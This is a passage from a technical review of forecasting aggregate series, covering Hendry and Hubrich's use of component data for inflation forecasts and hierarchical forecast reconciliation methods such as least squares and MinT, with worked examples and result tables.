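This method adds component data but still forecasts the total with a single equation, so it can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the level at which the forecaster works. In the earlier example, a company's product A draws customers from product B with a delay. If A's sales are one unit above normal, 0.9 units carry over to the next period and B loses 0.6 units, so the next total is 0.3 units above normal, plus shocks. An equation for the total that includes A's past sales has an MSE of 2.00, compared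 with 2.10 for the direct forecast and 2.69 for the sum of separate forecasts. Component data therefore reduce the MSE by 0.10, while forecasting each product from its own past raises it from 2.00 to 2.69. Someone who compared only the direct forecast with the summed forecasts might conclude that the component data were useless.

### Three forecasts of one total

Suppose two components follow a first-order vector autoregression, so that each depends on the latest values of both:

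next y₁ = a₁₁y₁ + a₁₂y₂ + v₁
next y₂ = a₂₁y₁ + a₂₂y₂ + v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are unpredictable shocks, and the total is Y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂. With known coefficients and fixed weights, the three forecasts of the next total are

bottom-up: w₁(a₁₁y₁ + a₁₂y₂) + w₂(a₂₁y₁ + a₂₂y₂)

from past totals: (a₁₁ + a₂₂)Y + (a₁₂a₂₁ − a₁₁a₂₂)Y₋₁ − γu

from past components: c₁y₁ + c₂y₂

In the forecast from past totals, Y₋₁ is the previous total, u is that forecast's latest error, and γ depends on the coefficients and the shocks. In the forecast from past components, c₁ = w₁a₁₁ + w₂a₂₁ and c₂ = w₁a₁₂ + w₂a₂₂. Multiplying out the bottom-up forecast also gives c₁y₁ + c₂y₂, so it is identical to the forecast from past components, and both have the error w₁v₁ + w₂v₂. The forecast from past totals usually has a larger error because it uses less information.

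The new method doesn't need a forecast of the weights, because it regresses the total on past components, and the estimated coefficients c₁ and c₂ already include the weights. But these estimates become outdated when the weights change. If A persists at a rate of 0.9, B is noise and A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the correct coefficient on A rises from 0.45 to 0.54. A regression on old data still gives 0.45, while a bottom-up forecaster who knows the new weight can adjust at once.

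With fixed weights and least squares estimation, the direct and bottom-up forecasts of the total are also identical if every component equation uses the same predictors as the equation for the total. The new method can therefore beat a bottom-up forecast of this kind only by using different predictors, usually fewer.

### Why more information may not improve a forecast

Hendry and Hubrich distinguish predictability, which depends on the series and the available information, from "forecastability", which concerns the accuracy a forecaster achieves with an estimated model. More information can't reduce predictability, but it can easily make an estimated model's forecasts less accurate.

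For example, suppose A and B persist at rates of 0.9 and 0.8, with independent shocks of variance 1. If the coefficients are known, adding A's latest sales to an equation that contains the latest total reduces the MSE by 0.018. Estimating the extra coefficient from T periods adds about 2/T to the MSE, so including A's sales improves the forecast only when T exceeds about 110. If B is pure noise, the reduction is 0.68, and a few periods are enough.

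Hendry and Hubrich also rewrite the equation so that it contains the latest total:

next total = κY + (c₁ − κw₁)y₁ + (c₂ − κw₂)y₂ + shocks

The components help forecast the total only to the extent that their coefficients in this equation differ from zero, and a forecaster can exploit them only if those coefficients are reasonably stable. Changes in the weights, the components' effects or κ alter the equation. A change in the correlations among components does not affect the coefficients, but it changes how much accuracy the forecaster loses by omitting a component. Hendry and Hubrich argue that all of these changes except a change in κ favour an equation based only on the total's past values.

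Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, added an analysis of structural change. They found that a shift in the coefficients when the forecast is made changes the methods' absolute accuracy but not their relative accuracy, because none of them can anticipate it. In the example where A persists at 0.9 and B is noise, an unexpected drop of 5 in the next total would raise both MSEs by 25, from 2.00 and 2.48 to 27.00 and 27.48.

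A shift in the data affects the methods differently. Suppose B's normal sales rose by 5 in the latest period. The equation with component data gives B no weight, so its next forecast is 5 too low on average and its MSE is 27. The direct forecast responds to the jump in the total and has an MSE of 7.8. If A's normal sales had risen by 5 instead, the MSE would be 2.25 for the equation with component data and still 7.8 for the direct forecast.

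The 2011 article also covers errors in the data. Suppose the latest figures credit some of A's sales to B, or the reverse, while the total is correct. If the misallocated amount has a standard deviation of m, it adds 0.81m² to the MSE of the forecast that uses A's sales and leaves the direct forecast's MSE unchanged. Component data stop helping once m exceeds about 0.77, which is less than the standard deviation of one period's shock.

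### Euro-area and American inflation

Hendry and Hubrich tested the method on monthly euro-area consumer prices from 1992 to 2001, divided into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. They made 36 forecasts of annual inflation at each horizon. The table gives each root mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression using only past headline inflation.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
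|---|---|---|---|
| Equation for the total with all five components | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| The same, with predictors selected by a program | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| The same, with only energy and the two food components | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Separate component autoregressions, added up | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Joint model of the components, added up | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.89 |

Component data reduced the error in only one case, by 0.003 percentage points. Even the rule for choosing the number of lags in the autoregression affected the error more. A more permissive rule reduced the error by 6% at six months but raised it by 24% at twelve.

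The new method looks much better than the joint component model at twelve months, but the two used different numbers of lags and different predictors. When Hendry and Hubrich added up component forecasts made with the same predictors as the equation for the total, the ratio was 1.09, compared with 1.08 for that equation. Under the least-squares result, the two ratios should be close when weights change only slowly.

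Hendry and Hubrich made the longer forecasts one month at a time, so predicting the total two months ahead also required equations to predict next month's components. A forecaster can avoid this by regressing inflation over the next twelve months on today's component data. They did so in further tests, adding either a single component or a few factors to the autoregression. Factors are weighted averages that summarise the components' common movements. Each cell below gives the error ratios at 1, 6 and 12 months, and a ratio below 1 means component data helped.

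| Added to the autoregression | Euro area, data to 2001 | Euro area, data to 2004 | US, data from 1990 | US, data from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | 1.02, 1.02, 1.01 | 1.03, 1.06, 1.03 | 0.97, 0.98, 1.02 | 1.01, 0.93, 0.89 |
| One factor | 1.04, 1.20, 1.12 | 1.06, 1.17, 1.12 | 1.03, 1.04, 1.01 | 0.93, 0.88, 0.80 |
| Two factors | 0.99, 1.16, 1.00 | 1.14, 1.23, 1.16 | 1.02, 1.11, 1.16 | 1.04, 0.88, 0.77 |
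| Three factors | 1.07, 1.12, 0.93 | 1.31, 1.34, 1.30 | 1.03, 1.01, 1.08 | 0.97, 0.93, 0.89 |
| Average of single-component forecasts | 1.01, 1.02, 1.02 | 1.01, 1.02, 1.02 | 0.97, 0.99, 1.02 | 1.00, 0.94, 0.90 |

For the euro area, three factors reduced the twelve-month error by 7% in the original data but raised it by 30% in data that ran three years longer. Unprocessed food was the only single component that beat the autoregression at every horizon in the original data. In the longer data, its advantage disappeared at one month and nearly disappeared at twelve. Hendry and Hubrich blame changing weights and correlations. For example, the correlation between monthly changes in headline and services prices was 0.71 in data ending in January 1998 and 0.49 in data ending in December 2001.

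The American results with data from 1980 look much more favourable, but the benchmark was weaker. At twelve months, the autoregression had a root mean squared error of 0.98 percentage points when estimated from 1980 and 0.78 when estimated from 1990. The two-factor model estimated from 1980, which was the best of many models, had an error of about 0.75. That is 23% lower than the error of the autoregression estimated from 1980, but only 4% lower than that of the one estimated from 1990.

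Hendry and Hubrich think the 1980s helped because inflation and its components varied more then, which made the components' effects easier to estimate. A 2010 working paper with the same title as the 2011 article reports that simulations and forecasts of American inflation before and after 1984 supported the method.

### When a higher error still contains evidence

Hubrich and West (2008), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, explain why such comparisons are biased against component data. If the components have no effect, an equation that includes them should have a higher MSE than one that leaves them out, because estimating their coefficients adds noise to the forecasts. Equal MSEs would therefore suggest that the components contain useful information.

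In the euro-area test, adding five useless predictors would have raised the one-month MSE by about 5% to 7%, given 73 to 108 months of data. The actual increase was 9%, so these components seem to have contributed very little.

Hubrich and West correct for the noise by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's MSE. Suppose the autoregression has an MSE of 1.00, the equation with components has 1.04, and the average squared difference is 0.07. The adjusted MSE is 0.97, which is below 1.00 and suggests that the components have some predictive value. But the forecaster would still have done better without them, so the adjusted test is a poor guide to which estimated equation to use.

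They also allow for the number of models a researcher tries. A one-sided test of one model at the 10% level requires a t-statistic of 1.28. If the researcher tries two models with uncorrelated statistics and reports the better one, the threshold should be 1.63.

### Selection, factors and shrinkage

With dozens of components, a forecaster has to limit the number of coefficients or their size. Dropping predictors works well if a few components matter a great deal and the rest do not, but less well if many each matter a little. For example, if a coefficient's true value equals the standard error of its estimate, keeping the predictor adds as much to the MSE on average as dropping it, while halving the estimated coefficient adds only half as much. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients in this way, and LASSO also drops some predictors.

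In the rewritten equation above, shrinking only the coefficients on the components moves the forecast towards one based on the latest total. If the equation contains the components but not the total, shrinking every coefficient moves the forecast towards a constant, which is a poor forecast for a persistent series such as inflation.

Factors reduce the number of coefficients by combining components, but the combination that explains most of their movement may be of little use for predicting inflation. It may also resemble headline inflation, which the equation already includes. Boaretto and Medeiros (2023), in *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, found that the factor capturing most of the variation in their predictors was not relevant for forecasting Brazilian inflation. They recommend a method that can discard factors as well as individual series.

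Boaretto and Medeiros forecast inflation from January 2014 to June 2022 with methods including ridge regression, factor models, random forests and a form of LASSO. At many horizons, adding up component forecasts was about as accurate as forecasting headline inflation directly. Machine learning generally beat traditional models, especially for the components. But the component equations could also include past prices of other components, which the direct equations did not, so the comparison again changed both the data and the level of aggregation.

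Recent tests closer to Hendry and Hubrich's proposal have had mixed results. Babii and colleagues' nowcasts of euro-area growth mostly became less accurate when they put every country's predictors into one equation. Selecting sparse networks of price series helped Nason and Palasciano forecast British inflation.

Chen and colleagues selected whole forecasts instead of single predictors. They tested the price-tag forecast before adding it to their combination, because each unhelpful forecast weakens the guarantee on the combination's accuracy.

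### No forecasts for the components

Hendry and Hubrich's method forecasts only the total. A central bank that has to explain why it expects inflation to fall would also want to know whether the fall will come from energy or services. The coefficients don't show this, because each one combines a component's persistence with its effects on the other components. In the example of products A and B, the coefficient of 0.3 on A's sales is the 0.9 that carries over minus the 0.6 that B loses.

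The company could forecast each product separately for its stock planning, but those forecasts will rarely add up to the forecast of the total. Suppose A's sales are 10 above normal and B's are normal. The equation for the total predicts that total sales will be 3 above normal. Forecasts based on each product's own past predict that A's sales will be 9 above normal and B's will be normal, so the company would order stock for three times the increase it forecasts for the total.

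## How reconciliation combines forecasts from every level

When a company's product forecasts do not add up to its forecast of total sales, at least one forecast must be wrong, but the company may not know which. In 2011 Hyndman and colleagues proposed adjusting all of them. Their method starts with a separate base forecast of every series at every level, made in whatever way suits that series. The forecaster then reconciles the base forecasts by adjusting them until the components sum to the total. Forecasts that add up in this way are called coherent.

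Hyndman and colleagues note that Kahn had already called in 1998 for a method with the good features of both bottom-up and top-down forecasting, but had not proposed one.

### One formula for every method

A "summing matrix", S, records how the series add up. If b lists the values of the components and y lists the values of all the series, including the totals, then

y = Sb

For a total with two components, A and B, S has three rows. The row (1, 1) adds A and B to give the total, (1, 0) picks out A, and (0, 1) picks out B. A larger hierarchy also needs a row for each subtotal. For a weighted total such as euro-area inflation, the top row contains the weights.

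If ŷ lists the base forecasts, Hyndman and colleagues showed that the existing methods all have the form

ỹ = SGŷ

where ỹ lists the final forecasts. The matrix G has a row for each component and a column for each series. It turns the base forecasts into one forecast per component, and S then adds these up. The final forecasts are therefore coherent whatever numbers G contains. Hyndman and colleagues called this matrix P, but many later papers use G.

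If the series are ordered total, A, B, the rows of G for the bottom-up method are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the method ignores the forecast of the total. For a top-down method that gives A a share p of the total, the rows are (p, 0, 0) and (1 − p, 0, 0), so it uses only the forecast of the total. Other choices of G use all three forecasts.

### Keeping forecasts right on average

Suppose the base forecasts are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. If β lists the expected values of the components, the average base forecast is Sβ and the average final forecast is SGSβ. The two are equal for every possible β only if

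SGS = S

Multiplying both sides by (S′S)⁻¹S′, where S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped, gives the equivalent condition GS = I. Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The condition means that reconciliation must not change forecasts that already add up.

The bottom-up method satisfies this condition, but the top-down method doesn't. Suppose the base forecasts are 100 for the total, 60 for A and 40 for B. They already add up, but a top-down method with equal shares changes them to 100, 50 and 50. If 60 and 40 are the correct expected values, the new forecasts are too low for A and too high for B.

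Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) show in *Hierarchical forecasting* that top-down forecasts can sometimes be unbiased, although Hyndman and colleagues concluded that they never can be. The condition SGS = S guarantees unbiased forecasts for every β, but a forecaster needs them only for the values of β that can occur. In their counterexample, A and B respond identically to a shared influence, so their expected values are always equal. Splitting an unbiased forecast of the total in half then gives unbiased forecasts of both. Fixed shares give unbiased forecasts in this way whenever each component's expected share of the total is constant.

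### The smallest adjustment

Many choices of G satisfy the condition. Hyndman and colleagues chose the one that changes the base forecasts least, as measured by the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the base forecasts are 100 for the total, 50 for A and 44 for B. The component forecasts add up to 94, which leaves a gap of 6. The reconciled forecasts a and b minimise

(100 − a − b)² + (50 − a)² + (44 − b)²

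Setting the derivatives to zero gives

2a + b = 150
a + 2b = 144

The solution is 52 for A and 46 for B, which makes the total 98. The method has split the gap equally, lowering the total by 2 and raising each component by 2. For any hierarchy, the same calculation gives

G = (S′S)⁻¹S′

In the example, the reconciled total is two-thirds of the direct forecast of 100 plus one-third of the bottom-up forecast of 94. The reconciled forecast of A is two-thirds of its own base forecast of 50 plus one-third of 56, the direct forecast of the total minus the base forecast of B.

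Least squares comes with a guarantee that holds however the forecast errors behave. The actual outcomes must add up, and the reconciled forecasts are the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

squared errors of base forecasts = squared errors of reconciled forecasts + squared adjustments

where each term is a sum over all the series. The three adjustments of 2 have squares that sum to 12, so reconciliation reduces the summed squared error by exactly 12, whatever the outcomes. If sales turn out to be 100 in total, 54 for A and 46 for B, the sum falls from 20 to 8. But the guarantee covers only the sum. The forecast of the total was exactly right before the adjustment, and now it is 2 too low.

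Dividing the gap equally can produce odd results. If the base forecasts are 94 for the total, 99 for A and 1 for B, least squares lowers both component forecasts by 2 and predicts negative sales of B. The weights on the direct and bottom-up forecasts of the total also depend only on the structure of the hierarchy. For a total with n components, least squares gives the direct forecast a weight of n/(n + 1) and the bottom-up forecast 1/(n + 1). With 99 components, the bottom-up forecast gets 1% of the weight, however accurate it has been.

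Hyndman and colleagues justified these weights with a regression. They wrote the base forecasts as

ŷ = Sβ + ε

where ε contains the differences between the base forecasts and the true expected values. Later papers call these differences coherence errors. The best weights depend on Σ, the matrix of the variances and covariances of ε, which is hard to estimate. Hyndman and colleagues therefore assumed that the coherence errors approximately add up in the same way as the data, and proved that Σ then drops out and leaves the least-squares formula.

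The assumption that the coherence errors add up exactly is a poor reason to choose least squares. If it were true, the base forecasts would add up too, and every G that satisfies GS = I would leave them unchanged, so the bottom-up method would be just as good. A better justification is to assume that the coherence errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which also leads to the least-squares formula. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) presents the method this way.

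### Using past errors to set the weights

Statisticians who compile national accounts faced a similar problem much earlier. They estimate the parts of an economy from different sources, and the estimates often fail to balance. In 1942 Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade studied how to adjust the estimates according to their precision, so that the least reliable figures change most. In 1978 Byron restated the task as a constrained optimisation problem. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among the sources of the regression methods that forecasters now use.

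Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody ever learns the true values of the national accounts, whereas a company eventually learns its actual sales and can measure how accurate each forecast was. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) used this advantage to develop minimum trace reconciliation, or MinT, in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*.

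They first showed that forecasters cannot estimate Σ in practice, because coherence errors are distances from the true expected values, which nobody observes. With a total and two components, each period provides three base forecasts but has two unknown expected values. The only usable information left is the gap between the total's forecast and the sum of the component forecasts. A history of these gaps shows how much the gap varies, but not how much of that variation comes from each forecast.

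MinT instead uses W, the matrix of the variances and covariances of the base forecast errors, y − ŷ. A forecaster can calculate these errors once the outcomes are known. If GS = I, the errors of the reconciled forecasts are SG(y − ŷ), and their covariance matrix is SGWG′S′. The trace of this matrix is the sum of the error variances of all the series. MinT chooses the G with the smallest trace that satisfies GS = I.

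Ando and Narita (2022), in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, give a short derivation. They attach a matrix of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, to the condition GS = I and set the derivative with respect to G to zero:

2S′SGW = ΛS′

Solving for G gives

G = ½(S′S)⁻¹ΛS′W⁻¹

Multiplying by S and applying GS = I shows that ½(S′S)⁻¹Λ must equal (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹. The solution is therefore

G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹

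If all the base forecast errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, this reduces to least squares.

The MinT solution stays the same even if some series matter more than others. Ando and Narita use the example of GDP, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. A government that cares mostly about GDP might give the error variance of GDP more weight in the sum that MinT minimises. This would replace S′S in the derivation with another matrix, which would cancel in the same way. MinT minimises the error variance of every series at once, so getting the best forecast of GDP doesn't require a worse forecast of consumption.

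### A worked example

Suppose the base forecasts of 100, 50 and 44 have independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the total and 4 for each component. With independent errors and a single total, MinT divides the gap in proportion to the error variances, which sum to 9 here. The total therefore falls by one-ninth of the gap of 6, and each component rises by four-ninths of it.

| Method | Total | A | B | Error variance, total | Error variance, each component |
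|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 50 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| Bottom-up | 94 | 50 | 44 | 8 | 4 |
| Least squares | 98 | 52 | 46 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| MinT | 99.33 | 52.67 | 46.67 | 0.89 | 2.22 |

MinT's forecast of the total is a weighted average of the direct and bottom-up forecasts:

8/9 × 100 + 1/9 × 94 = 99.33

Its error variance is

(8/9)² × 1 + (1/9)² × 8 = 0.89

The bottom-up forecast has eight times the error variance of the direct forecast, but a small weight on it still helps because the two errors are independent. Least squares gives it a weight of one-third, which is large enough to make the forecast of the total less accurate than the direct forecast alone. Grunfeld and Griliches's argument favours the direct forecast, and Orcutt's favours the bottom-up forecast. MinT uses both, with weights that depend on the size of their past errors and how those errors are related.

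MinT is more accurate than least squares on average, but in a given period it can have a larger summed squared error than the base forecasts, which least squares never does. If the outcomes were 94, 50 and 44, the summed squared error would be 36 for the base forecasts, 24 for least squares and 43 for MinT.

Independent errors may seem unrealistic, because an unexpected jump in A's sales makes the forecasts of both A and the total too low. But such surprises do not change the weights. Wickramasuriya splits the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors into two parts:

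W = SΩS′ + Σ

The SΩS′ part comes from surprises in the outcomes that nobody could have predicted from past data, and Σ comes from the coherence errors. Surprises at lower levels sum to those at higher levels, so they don't affect the gap, and the formula for G gives the same answer with W as with Σ. MinT therefore finds the weights that the 2011 regression required, even though nobody can estimate Σ.

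Even the best weights can do little to improve accuracy when most of the error comes from unpredictable events. Suppose the variances of 1, 4 and 4 refer only to the coherence errors, and unpredictable events add an independent error with a variance of 10 to each of A and B. The error variance is then 21 for the direct forecast and 28 for the bottom-up forecast. MinT still gives them weights of 8/9 and 1/9, but this reduces the error variance of the total only from 21 to 20.89, or about 0.5%.

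### What the gap reveals

Nguyen and colleagues describe MinT differently, as adding a multiple of the gap to each base forecast. The multiple comes from a regression of that series' past errors on past gaps. In a larger hierarchy, each total and subtotal has its own gap, and the regression includes all of them.

For the company whose product A draws customers from product B, the forecasts were 3 above normal for the total, 9 above normal for A and normal sales for B, so the gap is 3 − 9 − 0 = −6. The forecasts of the total and of A already make the best use of past data, but the forecast of B doesn't account for the 6 units that B will lose to A. When the gap was −6 in the past, the forecast of B was 6 too high on average, while the errors in the other two forecasts were unrelated to the gap. MinT therefore leaves the total at 3 and A at 9, and lowers B to 6 below normal. A correct joint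 model of the two products would give the same forecasts. Least squares would change all three, to 5 for the total, 7 for A and −2 for B.

MinT worked so well here because the gap contained the information about A that the forecast of B lacked. But the proof that MinT is optimal assumes that the base forecasts are conditionally unbiased, which means that nobody could predict their errors from the past of any series in the hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues call this a very strong requirement. Most reconciliation studies forecast each series only from its own past, so the assumption usually fails, and the base forecasts may contain useful information that the gaps do not.

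The forecaster also has to estimate W. Nguyen and colleagues use 112 series of Australian tourism data: one national total, 7 states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. W has 6,328 distinct variances and covariances, and they start with only 120 months of data. Wickramasuriya and colleagues proposed a version of MinT that shrinks the estimated covariances towards zero but leaves the variances unchanged.

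Other versions ignore the covariances. One uses the estimated variance of each series' errors, while another needs no error history because it assumes that a series' error variance is proportional to the number of components it contains. For a total with 99 components, this assumption gives the direct and bottom-up forecasts equal weights, whereas least squares gives the direct forecast 99% of the weight and the bottom-up forecast 1%.

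### Reconciliation as forecast combination

Forecasters often average several forecasts of the same quantity. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to choose the weights that minimise the error variance of the average. If the direct forecast has error variance v, the bottom-up forecast has error variance w, and the two errors have covariance c, the best weight on the bottom-up forecast is

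(v − c)/(v + w − 2c)

In the worked example, the weight is (1 − 0)/(1 + 8 − 0), or 1/9, the same as under MinT. With the added surprises, it is (21 − 20)/(21 + 28 − 40), which is also 1/9.

The weight on the bottom-up forecast can be negative. If the error variance is 4 for the direct forecast and 9 for the bottom-up forecast, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 4.8 and the weight is −0.24. With a direct forecast of 100 and a bottom-up forecast of 94, the reconciled total is 101.4, higher than either. The bottom-up forecast tends to miss in the same direction as the direct forecast, but by more, so if it is the lower of the two, both are probably too low.

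*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that MinT is equivalent to this kind of averaging in any hierarchy. Hollyman and colleagues (2021) had found a more limited link, which assumed uncorrelated errors among the components.

The proof starts from the fact that a hierarchy provides several forecasts of each component. Suppose the company sells both products in two stores, so that A is the sum of A1 and A2, and B is the sum of B1 and B2. It can forecast A1 directly, or forecast a larger total and subtract its forecasts of the rest of that total. The table shows the weights that MinT gives to these candidate forecasts if all seven base forecasts have independent errors with a variance of 1.

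| Candidate forecast of A1 | Error variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 62% |
| A − A2 | 2 | 24% |
| Total − B − A2 | 3 | 10% |
| Total − A2 − B1 − B2 | 4 | 5% |

The weights sum to 100% apart from rounding. Combining the direct forecast of A1 with the other candidates reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.62, even though the other candidates are all less accurate and their errors are correlated because they all use the forecast of A2.

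Li and colleagues show that each component needs only one candidate for its own base forecast and one for each total or subtotal in the hierarchy. Any other unbiased way of calculating the component from the base forecasts is a combination of these. Every method that satisfies GS = I is therefore equivalent to weighting each component's candidates, with weights that sum to one, and adding up the results.

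They also prove that the forecaster can find the best weights for each component separately, using Bates and Granger's formula, and that the resulting forecasts are exactly those of MinT. This works even though the components' errors are correlated and their forecasts must add up to the total, because the correlations between different components' candidates do not affect the best weights. For the Australian tourism data, a forecaster could solve 77 problems with 36 weights each instead of one problem with 2,772 weights.

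The weights also make the adjustments easier to explain. Li and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose forecast for bottled water in one store changes because of forecasts for unrelated products and distant regions. A manager may reasonably distrust such a change, but a list of candidate forecasts and their weights at least shows which totals contributed to it and by how much.

Li and colleagues suggest penalising the weights of the indirect candidates, such as A − A2, when there is too little data to estimate the weights well. A larger penalty moves the forecasts closer to those of the bottom-up method. Alternatively, the forecaster can penalise differences between the weights, which moves each component's forecast towards a simple average of its candidates.

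## Whether reconciliation settles the dispute

In 2011 Hyndman and colleagues concluded that reconciliation outperforms existing methods and recommended it for routine use in business and industry. Their own tests only partly support that conclusion. In later tests, the accuracy of reconciled forecasts depended heavily on how the forecaster set the weights.

### Early simulations and tourism forecasts

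Hyndman and colleagues simulated eight components that add up in pairs to four subtotals, then two, then a grand total. They forecast each of the 15 series by exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent observations. Over 1,000 repetitions, least-squares reconciliation had the lowest average error for every series. Its root mean squared error for the grand total was 59, compared with 64 for the bottom-up method and 69 for the top-down method. Its average for the components was 11.8, compared with 13.5 for bottom-up and 135 for top-down.

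The top-down method did so badly on the components because the simulated series wander without a fixed level and can fall below zero, which makes a component's past share of the total almost meaningless. The bottom-up method is a fairer comparison, and reconciliation's average absolute error was about 11% lower. Reconciliation also improved on the base forecasts of the grand total, which the top-down method uses unchanged, and of all eight components, which the bottom-up method uses unchanged. Hyndman and colleagues did not report the errors of the base forecasts for the six subtotals.

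The standard test data for reconciliation are Australian "visitor nights", the nights that Australians spend away from home on trips within the country. *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism* (Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman, 2009) compared five methods on these data. Least-squares reconciliation and a top-down method that splits the total using shares from forecasts of the lower-level series did best. That top-down method also uses forecasts from every level, so its success doesn't support relying on the total alone.

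The 2011 article used a top-down method with fixed historical shares. The table shows its average percentage errors for forecasts one to eight quarters ahead.

| Level | Number of series | Top-down | Bottom-up | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 6.69 | 6.88 | 6.71 |
| Purpose of travel | 4 | 16.21 | 12.56 | 12.17 |
| Purpose by state or territory | 28 | 41.14 | 31.04 | 32.82 |
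| Capital city or elsewhere | 56 | 50.48 | 41.68 | 45.22 |

Each method was the most accurate in some part of the comparison. For the national total, the bottom-up forecast was the most accurate one quarter ahead, and the top-down forecast was from five quarters onwards. The bottom-up method was also the most accurate at the two most detailed levels, which contain 84 of the 89 series. Hyndman and colleagues attribute this to strong trends and seasonal patterns in even the most detailed data, and expect the method to do less well with noisier series. The bottom-up and least squares methods were both significantly more accurate than the top-down method, but did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.655). These results are a good argument against fixed shares, but they do not show that combining forecasts from all levels is more accurate than adding up the components.

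### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Least-squares reconciliation can't increase the total squared error across all series, but it can make many individual forecasts worse. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2021), in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*, tested it on 525 monthly tourism series. For the 304 most detailed series, it raised the MSE by an average of 14% relative to the base forecasts. Each time they made forecasts, it also predicted negative visitor nights for 15 to 119 series.

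MinT has a stronger guarantee. It assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased and that the forecaster knows the covariances of their errors. Wickramasuriya proved that, under these assumptions, no series has a higher MSE after MinT than before it, or than it would have under least squares. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, describe MinT as reducing the overall error, possibly at the expense of some levels. That does happen in practice, but it cannot happen when the assumptions hold.

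This guarantee fails if even one base forecast is biased. In the earlier example, the base forecasts had independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the total and 4 for each of A and B. The table below shows what happens if the forecast of B is also too low on average and the forecaster keeps the same weights. Each cell gives the MSEs for the total, A and B, in that order.

| Bias in the forecast of B | Base forecasts | MinT | B set to the total minus A |
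|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 4 | 0.89, 2.22, 2.22 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 13 | 1.00, 4.00, 5.00 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 29 | 1.20, 7.16, 9.94 | 1, 4, 5 |

When the base forecast of B has a bias of 5, MinT greatly improves it but passes part of the bias on to the forecast of A, whose MSE rises from 4 to 7.16. The forecaster would do better to ignore the base forecast of B and forecast B by subtracting the forecast of A from that of the total.

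MinT is also optimal only among methods that leave forecasts unchanged when they already add up. Wickramasuriya proved that a version without this restriction has an MSE no higher than MinT's for every series, provided the forecaster knows how the outcomes and the base forecasts vary together. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate this from past data.

### The cost of estimating the weights

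MinT's regression of past errors on past gaps has an estimation error of its own. Suppose there are k gaps and T periods of data, and the errors are normally distributed and independent over time. Estimating the k slopes then multiplies the remaining error variance by

(T − 1)/(T − k − 1)

Reconciliation therefore improves a forecast only if the gaps explain more than k/(T − 1) of the variance of its errors. With 120 months of data, this threshold is less than 1% for a single total and 24% for the tourism hierarchy with 76 regions, which has 29 totals and subtotals, not counting zones with only one region. The reconciliation weights involve the same trade-off between bias and variance as the choice between a biased macro equation and imprecise micro equations, which reconciliation was meant to spare forecasters.

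Wickramasuriya measured the loss of accuracy in a simulated hierarchy of 43 series with positively correlated errors. The table shows the change in overall MSE relative to the base forecasts. The first column of figures covers the data used to set the weights, and the others cover new observations.

| Method | Fitted data, 100 periods (%) | New data, 100 periods (%) | New data, 500 periods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
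| Bottom-up | −38.2 | −4.6 | −7.4 |
| Least squares | −18.0 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| MinT, variances only | −48.9 | −14.0 | −15.5 |
| MinT, all covariances | −60.6 | −15.1 | −23.5 |
| MinT, shrunken covariances | −55.7 | −17.3 | −23.0 |
| Unrestricted version | −87.5 | +9.2 | −31.0 |

The unrestricted version is the best in theory and was the best with 500 periods of data, but with 100 periods it was worse than not reconciling. Shrinking the covariances towards zero helped with 100 periods and made little difference with 500. With 100 periods, every method raised the MSE of the six subtotals, although most methods reduced the overall MSE.

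MinT performed less well on real data. Wickramasuriya forecast Australian tourism one month ahead, starting with ten years of data, and divided the national total either by purpose of travel or by state and territory. The table again shows changes in MSE relative to the base forecasts.

| Method | Australia, divided by purpose (%) | Four purposes (%) | Australia, divided by state (%) | Seven states and territories (%) |
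|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −9.6 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Least squares | −2.5 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| MinT, variances only | −6.5 | +2.6 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| MinT, all covariances | −5.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| MinT, shrunken covariances | −6.3 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Unrestricted version | −10.0 | −0.4 | +5.5 | +6.7 |

The bottom-up method did at least as well as least squares and every version of MinT in all four columns. In the division by state, MinT with all the covariances improved the fit of every series in the past data but made every new forecast worse, by between 0.8% for Tasmania and 5.5% for Victoria. This hierarchy has only one gap, so by the formula above, estimation error should have made the forecasts less than 1% worse. Most of the loss of accuracy probably had another cause, such as a change over time in how the forecast errors were related.

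### Four proposed repairs

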